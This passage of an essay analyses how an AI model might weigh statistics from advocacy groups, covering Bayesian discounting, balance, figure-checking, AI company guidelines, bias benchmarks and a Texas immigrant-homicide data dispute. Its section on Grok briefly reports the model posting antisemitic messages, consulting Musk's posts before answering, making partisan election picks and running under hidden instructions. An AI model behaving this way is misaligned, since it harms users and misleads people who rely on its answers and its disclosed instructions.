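where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker tends to choose statements that lead to high-value actions. The listener then works backwards with Bayes' rule, asking how likely the speaker would have been to make this statement if the action were good for the listener, and how likely if it were not.

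A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. A friend decides whether to recommend a credit card, which is worth +1 to the listener if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The friend may also earn a bonus if the listener signs up. Let J be the combined value from the formula above, and let the chance of a recommendation be 1/(1 + e⁻²ᴶ). The table shows how strongly a recommendation supports the conclusion that the card is good, expressed as a likelihood ratio.

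| Speaker's concern for the listener (λ) | No bonus | Bonus worth 1 | Bonus worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

A speaker's recommendation is weaker evidence when the speaker gets a bonus for making it, because the bonus is a second possible explanation for the recommendation. Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on. Rain is still possible, but the water is now weaker evidence of it. The bonus matters much less when the speaker cares about the listener.

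The researchers tested these predictions on 77 American adults, who imagined a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a card. The participants rated the card when the recommender would earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses reduced their ratings, and the reduction was smaller for people they considered more altruistic. With the stranger, some average ratings fell below neutral, so participants apparently suspected that the card was worse than others. The researchers did not fit the model to the data, and a credit card is a long way from a budget forecast. (Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use the model as a benchmark for AI systems.)

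Advocacy organizations also differ from the recommender in that they may be wrong about what is good for their readers. The Institute's staff may sincerely believe that defeating the wage rise would help the public, and the Alliance's staff may believe the same about passing it. Either group could care a great deal about its readers and still exaggerate for what it sees as their good. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes the speaker knows what is good for the listener. A high λ should therefore reassure readers less about a political claim than about a credit card recommendation.

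### Objections to discounting

Discounting the Institute's figure means treating its announcement as weaker evidence, because an announcement the Institute would have made whether or not the figure was right proves little. Courts allow lawyers to question a witness's motives for the same reason. Oktar and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning of a scientist's ties to lobbyists helped people interpret misleading evidence more accurately. A defender of discounting can still agree that judging a claim by its origin is a fallacy, usually called the genetic fallacy, and that the Institute's wanting its figure to be right doesn't make the figure less likely to be right.

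Discounting an organization's figure because it has a stake becomes a fallacy if the assistant treats the motive as evidence that the figure is false, or discounts the figure just as much after checking the work. Once the assistant has confirmed the records behind a claim, the only remaining doubt is about what the organization chose to include or leave out.

Labeling organizations as advocates causes more trouble, because scholars disagree about which ones are, and the size of the discount depends heavily on the answer. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a report in the highest range implies a best estimate of 733,000 lost jobs if the Institute's bias is 0.05, but 550,000 if it is 0.2. Oktar and colleagues suggest that partisans may assume that sources on the other side are self-interested, in which case two groups could hear the same testimony and remain as far apart as before. An assistant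 with political leanings could make the same assumption.

Basing the discount on an organization's stake in the question instead of its political leaning can avoid some of these disputes. There are fairly definite answers to whether the Institute campaigns against this wage rise and whether restaurant chains paid for its study. The same questions apply equally to a trade union and a business lobby. But the answers do not show how large the bias is, so two assistants that agree on every fact about the Institute's funding could still apply different discounts.

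A discount also penalizes organizations for stating their positions openly, which gives them a reason to hide those positions. With the numbers used earlier for an unreliable source, a prediction of heavy job losses from an open opponent of the rise raises a reader's probability from 0.50 to 0.68, while the same prediction from a source that seems to have no slant raises it to 0.75. The Institute could get the larger increase by paying a consultant to publish the paper, or by setting up a new body with a neutral name.

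A sensible response is to discount an organization that hides its funders at least as much as one that campaigns openly. This removes the reward for hiding funders, unless the organization hides them so well that readers don't notice. If readers know that some apparently neutral sources have hidden stakes, they have to discount the honest ones too. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken on stock analysts, some of whom have a reason to promote the shares they cover. Even a chance that an analyst has such a reason makes good news from any analyst less credible, while bad news can still be believable.

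Discounting is hardest to defend when the advocate holds the best data. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights and began in 1968 as part of Planned Parenthood, counted 930,160 abortions in the United States in 2020. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 620,327 for the same year. An assistant that rejected Guttmacher's figure as partisan and used the government's would have given a number one third lower.

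The CDC relies on data that state health departments send voluntarily, and California, Maryland and New Hampshire sent none for 2020. California alone had about 154,000 abortions by Guttmacher's count, half the difference between the CDC's total and Guttmacher's. Guttmacher contacts clinics, hospitals and doctors and estimates numbers for those that don't reply. The National Right to Life Committee, which campaigns against abortion, uses Guttmacher's counts in its own reports. For 2022 the CDC reported 613,383 abortions, with California again among the missing states. Guttmacher estimated about 1,038,000 for 2024, counting only abortions that clinicians provided in states without total bans. Because these two figures cover different years, the gap between them does not measure the CDC's undercount.

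Similar cases exist on the right. The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes on business and investment, compiles average combined state and local sales tax rates that people of all political views use.

A defender of discounting can reply that Guttmacher's stake in abortion policy gives it no obvious reason to prefer a high or low count of abortions. A high count might suggest that many women rely on abortion, or it might alarm people who want fewer of them. Nobody can correct for a slant without knowing its direction. A discount could still be reasonable for a Guttmacher estimate of the harm done by an abortion ban, where one answer clearly suits its position. This reply works, but it requires the assistant to judge each kind of figure separately instead of applying one rule to everything an organization publishes.

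### A flat discount or a track record

A flat discount treats careful and careless advocates alike. Suppose four groups oppose a minimum-wage rise, and their job-loss figures tend to be 50,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 350,000 too high. An assistant that knows only the average, 200,000, could subtract it from every figure. The typical error (the root mean square) would fall from 237,000 to 127,000, but the most careful group's figures would go from 50,000 too high to 150,000 too low. That group would also gain nothing from its care, since the assistant would subtract the same amount if the group were careless.

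The alternative is to base each group's correction on its own record. Suppose someone has checked k of a group's earlier figures against the truth, and each check is subject to random error with a standard deviation of s. If V is the variance of the slants across all the groups, and those slants follow a bell curve, the best correction is

w × (the group's own average error) + (1 − w) × (the average for all groups), where w = V / (V + s²/k)

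With no checks, w is 0 and the correction is flat. As checks accumulate, w moves toward 1 and the correction depends more on the group's own record. In this example, V is 127,000 squared and s might be 200,000. If a group's checked figures were 50,000 too high on average, its correction would be 157,000 after one check and 80,000 after ten.

The two approaches are therefore partly compatible, because a flat discount is a reasonable starting point for an organization with no record. Checking an organization's figures to build a record is difficult. For job-loss estimates, the record would have to come from other questions with clearer outcomes, and a group that forecasts budgets well may still estimate job losses poorly. An organization with a bad record could also reopen under a new name and be treated as average again. A somewhat larger discount for newcomers would discourage this, but it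 would also discount honest newcomers' figures somewhat too heavily.

### Grok's instruction to presume bias

In July 2025 xAI tried something close to a flat discount, although it applied to the media and not to advocacy organizations. In a passage quoted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective media viewpoints are biased and to find diverse sources representing all parties when a query involved "current events, subjective claims, or statistics". The passage therefore combined a discount with a form of balancing. In a copy of Grok 4's instructions that Willison posted on July 11 (simonw, 2025), the passage applied only to controversial queries that needed a search. By July 13 the presumption of bias covered X users as well as the media.

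Read literally, the instruction gave Grok a reason to doubt a newspaper columnist but not the Heritage Foundation or the Center for American Progress. It was also about viewpoints, so it is unclear whether Grok should have applied it to a number in a news story.

The New York Times tested Grok as the instructions changed. The Decoder reports that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The shift cannot be attributed entirely to the presumption about the media, because xAI had also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

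On July 8 Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. Willison at first suspected these two instructions, but xAI investigated and blamed other lines, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That line was not in the instructions xAI had published. Users also noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The Decoder points out that Grok's official instructions did not tell it to do this. On July 15 xAI added a line telling Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

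In October 2026 the research studio Convovo published a test in which it asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect ChatGPT.

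The searches seem to have greatly affected whether Grok chose a candidate, though choosing one is not a factual question. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. xAI publishes a collection of Grok's instructions, which the software directory SourcePulse describes as offering transparency into the assistant's behavior. But Begeek adds that Convovo's researchers detected additional, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests, so the public collection may not show everything that now affects how Grok treats its sources.

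## The case for presenting both sides' figures

If an assistant discounts the Open Enterprise Institute's figure too heavily, everyone who asks it about the minimum wage gets the same mistake. When thousands of people judge the two reports for themselves instead, some trust the Institute too much and others too little, so their errors partly cancel.

Askell and Carlsmith make a similar argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The document points out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also warns against making everyone's views alike, but it allows Claude to share its views and to call some claims false.

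The argument for presenting both sides is strongest on questions of value, because an assistant has no special standing to decide for voters whether a wage increase is worth some lost jobs. How many jobs would be lost is a factual question, so presenting both sides' estimates needs a further defense, which is that opposed advocates expose each other's omissions.

### How opposed advocates bring out the facts

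*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in its model can withhold facts but can't lie, because the reader can verify anything they state, whereas the expert in Crawford and Sobel's model can say anything.

Sometimes a single party is enough. Suppose the Institute has payroll records that put the job loss at one of five figures, which the reader considers equally likely: 100,000, 300,000, 500,000, 700,000 or 900,000. The Institute can publish the records or stay silent, and it wants the reader's estimate to be as high as possible.

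If the Institute's records show 900,000, the highest of the five possible figures, it will publish them. If it publishes nothing, readers can therefore rule out 900,000, and the average of the other four figures is 400,000. An Institute whose records show 700,000 would rather publish than have readers assume 400,000, so readers can rule out 700,000 too. The average is now 300,000, which gives an Institute with 500,000 a reason to publish, and the same reasoning then applies to 300,000. Only an Institute whose records show 100,000 gains nothing by publishing. A skeptical reader can therefore assume the lowest figure when the Institute publishes nothing, and will learn the true figure whether or not it publishes.

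This reader has to know that the records exist, that the Institute has them and that it wants a high number. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reader this sophisticated and well informed may not need competition, but few people who ask an assistant about the minimum wage fit that description.

Rivalry can help a less sophisticated reader. Suppose such a reader starts with an estimate of 500,000 and simply adjusts it as each piece of verified evidence arrives. Restaurant records from states that have raised their minimum wage would lower the estimate by 300,000, and payroll records from small towns would raise it by 100,000. A reader who saw both would settle on 300,000.

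Both organizations have both sets of records. The Wage Floor Alliance publishes the restaurant records, which lower the estimate to 200,000. That is too low, so the Institute publishes the small-town records, which raise it to the correct figure of 300,000. The reader reaches that figure without knowing what either organization wanted or wondering what it was hiding. The Alliance gains by supplying the missing facts whenever an estimate is too high, and the Institute gains by doing so whenever it is too low.

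If the assistant's search had found only the Institute's paper, the reader would have ended up at 600,000, twice the right answer. This is a good reason to look for the other side's work. But the reader in this example got closer to the truth by seeing the underlying records, which an assistant leaves out if it shows only the two headline figures.

### When both sides omit the same fact

In the invented reports, both organizations assume that 20 million workers would get a raise. If 8 million of them live in states that already require the proposed wage, only 12 million would get a raise. The Alliance's estimate of lost jobs should then be 60,000 instead of 100,000, and the Institute's should be 540,000 instead of 900,000.

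The Institute does not want to lower its figure. The Alliance would welcome a lower job-loss estimate, but its campaign promises a raise for 20 million people, and it would rather keep that number than correct it. Neither organization mentions the 8 million, so an assistant that presents both figures gives two numbers that are each two thirds too high.

Milgrom and Roberts's argument fails here because the organizations' interests are not opposed on this fact. A third organization might fix the problem. For example, a group that campaigns for workers in the high-wage states would gain by pointing out that the bill does nothing for those workers. The model is therefore a reason to consult more than two sides, as long as the extra organizations' interests differ from those of the first two.

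The argument also fails if the reader cannot check the evidence. If the restaurant records are confidential, the Alliance can describe them however it likes and the Institute can deny the description, leaving the reader with two conflicting claims. In the earlier example, where each organization had a 50 percent chance of being reliable, such a conflict left the reader's belief unchanged. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally sufficient when the reader is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

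### Two advocates or one investigator

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study how to motivate people to find it, and show that two partisans can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A government is considering a wage rise, and evidence may exist that the rise is too large, that it is too small, or both. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the government changes the proposal to match. If both or neither turn up, it leaves the proposal alone. Each search takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The government can't observe the effort, so it can pay the people who search only according to its final decision.

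The government could hire one investigator and pay a bonus whenever the proposal changes. But an investigator who finds evidence on both sides loses the bonus, because the two findings cancel out. The bonus must be about $8,300 to make it worthwhile to plan both searches instead of one, and the expected cost to the government is $3,500.

With two advocates, each looks for one kind of evidence and is paid only if the proposal changes in the direction that evidence supports. A bonus of about $4,800 is enough to motivate each of them, and the expected total payment is $2,000, which just covers their effort. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would persuade the single investigator to look for both kinds of evidence. An investigator who found both kinds would also be tempted to hide one of them.

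This is an argument for considering advocacy research, since the Alliance and the Institute may each find things a neutral body would not have looked for. The argument depends on both sides being able to afford research. If restaurant chains can pay for a hundred studies and low-paid workers for five, the Institute's longer list of findings may only reflect its larger budget.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

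OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current edition dates from October 29, 2026. It organizes the guidance around five underlying values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity remains a strong default, 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

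OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users who want a different factual stance must ask for it explicitly so that the change is visible. The company also promises never to use standing instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That would rule out a hidden instruction to favor one side's think tanks, but not a preference the model picked up by accident in training.

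The February 2025 edition of the Spec dealt more directly with conflicting sources. It told models to describe significant views fairly, especially those supported by reliable sources, to explain how much support each view has, and to give each one attention in proportion to that support. Under that rule, an assistant could give the Alliance's figure three sentences and the Institute's one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company will probably get fewer complaints if its assistant never says either side is wrong, so it has a reason to favor balanced answers even when they don't help the user much.

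In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions while remaining accurate and comprehensive, and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude's constitution repeats these rules.

The condition about consensus matters for advocacy figures because two campaign groups can publish numbers that differ by a factor of nine on a question researchers have largely settled. A conflict between their figures therefore doesn't prove that consensus is missing. The assistant also has to look at the research, which goes beyond balancing the two sides' figures.

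Several passages of the constitution weigh against automatically presenting both sides' figures. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. They call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy. They also forbid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. For example, "Estimates range from 100,000 to 900,000" is technically true, but an assistant could break this rule by saying it without mentioning that it has good reason to think the higher figure rests on a mistake.

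The full text of *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) says Claude should use good judgment about documents it finds by searching, for instance by trusting a well-established programming tool but being skeptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. A polished think-tank paper with a disputed model in its appendix falls somewhere in between. Askell and Carlsmith mention that Anthropic might issue more specific guidance on how to weigh search results of differing reliability.

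### The US government's neutrality rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for language models bought by federal agencies. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

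The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on how to write these principles into contracts, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The rules cover what the government buys, so they do not directly control what a company's assistant tells the public, though a developer may prefer to train one model for both government and public use.

The order's principles of accuracy and neutrality can conflict. If the evidence clearly favored the Alliance's figure, an accurate answer would look partisan to many of the Institute's supporters. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so its notion of neutrality is politically disputed. It doesn't tell a model to give opposing organizations equal space, and doing so would sometimes violate its accuracy requirement.

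### How researchers measure balance

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests on the same political topic from opposite sides. One request might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for one defending the Republican alternative. The company used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers.

An even-handed model engages with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Anthropic treats the differences among the top four as negligible, and newer models have since replaced most of the six. The grader also checked for refusals and for whether answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46 percent of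 its answers.

Using a Claude model to grade Claude invites suspicion, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness in 92 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the graders applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right, and Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. The test also covers mainly American politics and only single replies to short prompts.

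For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected about 180,000 judgments from some 10,000 Americans on how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents perceived most models as leaning left. Many Democrats saw this too, although Republicans saw a stronger lean. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant in the answers, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models.

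One test measures whether a model treats mirror-image requests alike, and the other measures whether readers feel that an answer leans to one side. Neither measures factual accuracy. An assistant that invented a job-loss figure for each side, with equal care, could do well on both. An accurate assistant could lose points on Anthropic's test if one side had better evidence, because the grader looks for similar strength of evidence in the two answers. It could also do badly on the test of perceived slant, since a true answer may feel slanted to people whose side it contradicts.

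### False balance

Journalists have long known that equal treatment can mislead. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to warming and that natural variation explained it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first.

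Presenting both sides may obscure expert consensus even if the assistant adds how many experts hold each view, a remedy that a defender of balancing might propose. In Koehler's (2016) *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, participants saw the number of experts on each side of various questions, including economic ones, and some also read a comment from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling strong consensus from weak consensus, even though they had the exact numbers.

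A better reply is that the assistant should give both sides' figures equal weight only where informed people without a stake also disagree. Where they don't, it would say plainly that one figure has little support, and mention that figure only because the user is likely to come across it. This avoids the newspapers' mistake, but it requires the assistant to judge the state of the research, which balancing was supposed to make unnecessary.

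### Who picks the two sides

Presenting both sides' figures requires choosing which organizations represent each side, and that choice can determine what the user believes. If four groups estimate job losses of 100,000, 250,000, 400,000 and 900,000, pairing the lowest with the highest suggests a midpoint of 500,000, while pairing the middle two suggests 325,000. An assistant whose search favors familiar names may make this choice without anyone intending it.

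Showing the two most extreme figures also rewards exaggeration. If readers settle near the midpoint, a group that had published 900,000 can move their estimate from 500,000 to 700,000 by publishing 1.3 million instead. The answer also leaves out any group that publishes a careful estimate of 400,000.

Pairing advocates can also leave out people who aren't campaigning at all. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that analyzes legislation for Congress, estimated the effect of raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. An assistant that quoted only the Economic Policy Institute, which supported a $15 minimum, and the Employment Policies Institute, which opposed it, would have left this out. (Both organizations go by the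 initials EPI, which doesn't help.)

An assistant can reduce these problems by choosing sources by a rule that doesn't depend on their conclusions. It could include the most recent estimate from each organization that did its own analysis, and any from official bodies, then group the estimates that use the same method. Five estimates based on three independent methods would then appear as three groups. This works for disputes with more than two positions, but it produces longer answers than many users want.

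### Unequal reliability

Even with the right organizations, treating them equally wastes information if one is more reliable than the other. Suppose the Institute has a 0.7 chance of being reliable and the Alliance 0.3, and that either, if unreliable, would make the claim that suits it 90 percent of the time (a = 0.9). The Institute claims that the wage rise would eliminate more than 500,000 jobs, and the Alliance denies it. The reader initially gives the Institute's claim a 0.50 probability of being true.

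With the formula for an unreliable source used earlier, the Institute's claim has a likelihood ratio of

(0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3) = 3.6

and the Alliance's denial has a ratio, in the other direction, of

(0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7) = 1.5

Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 2.4 to one, so belief in the claim should be 0.71. An assistant that gives both organizations the same weight leaves its belief at 0.50. If the Alliance were more reliable, belief should fall to 0.29.

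The defender of balancing can answer that the assistant may not know which organization is more reliable, and that a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good. If the right answer is 0.71, moving from 0.50 to 0.29 adds three times as much squared error as moving from 0.50 to 0.71 removes. An assistant that always moves all the way to one of these two figures therefore has to choose correctly more than three quarters of the time to do better than staying at 0.50.

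A language model doesn't have to rely entirely on its guess, however. If it has data on how often such guesses are right, it can use that rate to take a weighted average of the two answers.

| Chance that the assistant has correctly picked the Institute as more reliable | Best belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.54 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.71 |

Equal weight is exactly right in the first row, where the assistant's guess is no better than chance. When the guess is right 60 percent of the time, treating the organizations equally loses very little, and a developer might reasonably accept that loss to keep the assistant from taking sides on weak grounds. Equal treatment is much harder to justify when the guess is right 90 percent of the time.

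## The case for checking the figure itself

An assistant that tests a figure directly does not have to guess which organization is more reliable. If it uses a city's own records to confirm that restaurant employment fell, for example, it no longer has to rely on the Open Enterprise Institute's claim. Most published figures are based on data and a method, and an assistant that can search the web and run code can often find both.

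Checking also finds mistakes that discounting and balancing miss. Both hypothetical job-loss estimates, for example, include 8 million workers who would not get a raise. An assistant that looked up state minimum wages could correct the estimates to 60,000 and 540,000.

The assistant can do all this without deciding whether either organization counts as an advocate. Checking also gives organizations a reason to publish their data, since a group whose figures pass the check gets full credit for them.

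### How to check a figure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the original report. A newspaper may have rounded the figure, dropped a condition, or quoted an edition that the organization has since revised.
2. Write down the data source, the definition of the thing counted, the denominator, the period and the comparison. "Crime is higher" could refer to arrests or convictions, and to a comparison with citizens or with last year.
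3. Recompute the figure from the data, or from the totals in the report if the data are private.
4. Change the assumption that the two sides dispute, leave everything else alone, and see how far the figure moves.
5. Read the best reply from the other side.
6. Report what survives, and what would overturn it.

Reading the reply matters because recomputing the figure cannot show what an organization left out, such as the seven studies the Institute did not publish, and the Wage Floor Alliance has a motive to find them.

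### Homicide convictions in Texas

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors more legal immigration, and the Center for Immigration Studies (CIS) favors less. Since 2022 they have argued about whether illegal immigrants, the term both use, are more likely than other Texans to commit murder.

An assistant would probably meet the dispute secondhand. An August column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave homicide conviction rates in Texas of 2.2 per 100,000 for illegal immigrants and 3.0 for native-born Americans. It credited Cato and mentioned a couple of caveats that might raise the first rate. The figures come from *Illegal Immigrant Murderers in Texas, 2013–2022* (Nowrasteh, 2024), which counted 472 illegal immigrants and 7,109 native-born Americans convicted of homicide over the decade. On the other side, Kennedy, Richwine and Camarota argued in an October 2022 CIS report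 that illegal immigrants had a higher rate than the state average. Their main example was 2012, when they put the two rates at 3.9 and 3.0.

Both organizations use records from the Texas Department of Public Safety, because Texas is the only state that tracks convictions by immigration status. When police arrest someone, the state sends their fingerprints to the Department of Homeland Security, which recognizes only people it has encountered before. Someone who crossed the border undetected has no file, so the state puts that person in an "other or unknown" category with native-born Americans. If the person goes to prison, officials may investigate further and discover the error.

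The two organizations differed on whether to count people whom officials identified as illegal immigrants only in prison. Cato's early studies left them out, and CIS included them. For 2012, CIS calculates a rate of 2.7 without them and 3.9 with them. The state average falls between the two, so this decision determines whether the rate for illegal immigrants is below or above average.

The organizations also used different population estimates. In its reply that month, the Cato Institute compared the inputs for 2018, so a reader can change one at a time. The table shows the resulting homicide convictions per 100,000 illegal immigrants.

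| Estimated number of illegal immigrants in Texas, 2018 | With Cato's 46 convictions | With CIS's 56 convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78 million (Center for Migration Studies, used by CIS) | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.86 million (Cato) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.94 million (Homeland Security) | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Cato accused CIS of picking a population estimate lower than its own research implied. Richwine and Kennedy (2022), in *Continued Misuse of Texas Crime Data*, answered that Cato's first two studies had used the same source. Judging by the table, the choice of population estimate seems to matter less than the number of convictions. Switching from the smallest population to the largest lowers the rate by 0.2 or 0.3, while the ten extra convictions raise it by about 0.5.

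The comparison group also matters. Texas had 867 homicide convictions in 2018 among about 28.7 million people, or 3.0 per 100,000. The native-born rate was higher, at 3.2 according to Cato's calculation in The Washington Times (2022), because the state average includes legal immigrants, who have a low rate. CIS's figure of 3.1 is above the state average but below the native-born rate. Chance alone would typically move a count of 56 up or down by 7 or 8 (its square root), or about 0.4 per 100,000, so one year's data are not enough to establish a difference this small.

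### How many missing convictions would reverse the result

By February 2024 Nowrasteh had accepted that his earlier work missed some people identified in prison, but he claimed that CIS's data counted others twice. Richwine (2024), in *Cato’s Brazenly False Claim About Our Illegal Immigrant Crime Research*, denied the double counting. He quoted an email from a state official, who said the prison column contains only people who had not been identified at arrest.

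The state's published totals allow a rough test for double-counting. According to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Texas Criminal Illegal Noncitizen Data* (2020), a page that now runs to the end of 2025, officials have identified about 34,000 prisoners as illegal immigrants. They had missed 11,000 of these at arrest, so adding all 34,000 to the arrest count would count the other 23,000 twice. Since June 2011, the 11,000 have had 118 homicide convictions, compared with 590 for people identified at arrest, so adding only the 11,000 raises the total by 20 percent. CIS's 2018 count is 22 percent above Cato's, about what one would expect without double-counting. Its 2012 rate rises by 44 percent, which is harder to judge because officials had nine years to investigate those prisoners.

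Nowrasteh's 2024 study avoids the problem. He asked the state for separate counts of people identified only at arrest, only in prison, and both ways. Cato now includes the people CIS said it should, and still finds a lower rate for illegal immigrants.

That rate depends on a larger population than Cato had estimated earlier. Nowrasteh's published totals imply an average of about 2.1 million illegal immigrants, while Cato's earlier estimate for 2018 was 1.86 million. If the population had stayed at the table's smallest estimate, 1.78 million, all decade, the rate would be 2.6 instead of 2.2, still below the native-born rate of 3.0.

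The remaining doubt concerns people whom officials never identified. Kennedy and colleagues show that identification takes years: in data from 2021, people identified in prison added 1.2 to the rate for 2012 but only 0.5 to the rate for 2019. The later years of Nowrasteh's decade are therefore probably still missing some convictions. Let x be the number of illegal immigrants whom the state has wrongly left in the native-born group. Using the populations that Nowrasteh's totals imply, added up over ten years and expressed in millions, the two rates are equal when

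(472 + x) / 21.2 = (7,109 − x) / 235.7

which gives an x of about 154. Officials would have to have missed about a quarter of all the illegal immigrants convicted of homicide. With the smaller population, x is only 61, or about a tenth of them. Cato's conclusion therefore survives a smaller population or a moderate undercount, but it might not survive both.

Recomputing the figures also turns up an arithmetic error on one side and an unexplained change on the other. Nowrasteh (2024), in *Laken Riley's Death Made the News, but Here's the Real Story*, wrote that illegal immigrants would still have a lower homicide rate than native-born Americans if their true rate were 50 percent above their conviction rate. But raising their conviction rate of 2.2 by 50 percent gives 3.3, which is higher than the native-born rate of 3.0. Kennedy and colleagues write that updated data moved the 2015 rate from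 8 percent below the state average to 20 percent above it. By Cato's count, CIS had added about 17 percent to the convictions, which would raise the rate to only 8 percent above the average. The rest must come from another change, perhaps a revised population estimate.

Both sides question conviction rates that cover all crimes. Nowrasteh reports that illegal immigrants' rate is about half the native-born rate, but he urges caution about this figure. CIS calls such figures practically meaningless because people who commit minor offenses seldom stay in custody long enough for officials to establish their immigration status. An assistant should therefore not use the all-crimes figure, even though it is the most striking number in Cato's paper.

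A checked answer could be short: "In Texas from 2013 to 2022, known illegal immigrants had a lower homicide conviction rate than native-born Americans (2.2 versus 3.0 per 100,000). Depending on the population estimate, the difference would disappear if the state had failed to identify between a tenth and a quarter of the illegal immigrants it convicted." The answer should also say that no other state keeps comparable records.

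### Two ways of counting propaganda in AI answers

Two studies can seem to disagree because they count different things. *AI-Amplified Narratives*, published in March 2026 by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported that 57 percent of AI responses about three international conflicts cited state-aligned propaganda. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots did surprisingly well. NPR ran its test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

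| | FDD | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 180 on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | 30 based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran |
| Systems | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Six chatbots and four search engines |
| Main measure | Whether a response cited any outlet that FDD's experts considered state-aligned | Whether a response rejected the false story |
| Comparison with search engines | A few spot checks on Google | First-page results for the same questions |
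| Main result | 57 percent did | About three quarters did |

FDD's percentage does not measure how often the answers were wrong. A response with a correct ceasefire date would count toward it if the response linked to Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster. FDD found that the linked articles were often more extreme than the answers.

The result also depends on the definition of "state-aligned". FDD excluded the BBC, which has state funding but editorial freedom, and included Al Jazeera, pointing to its funding, its ties to Qatar's ruling family and the country's lack of press freedom. A reader could reasonably disagree about Al Jazeera, which models cited in answers to 70 percent of the neutral questions about Gaza.

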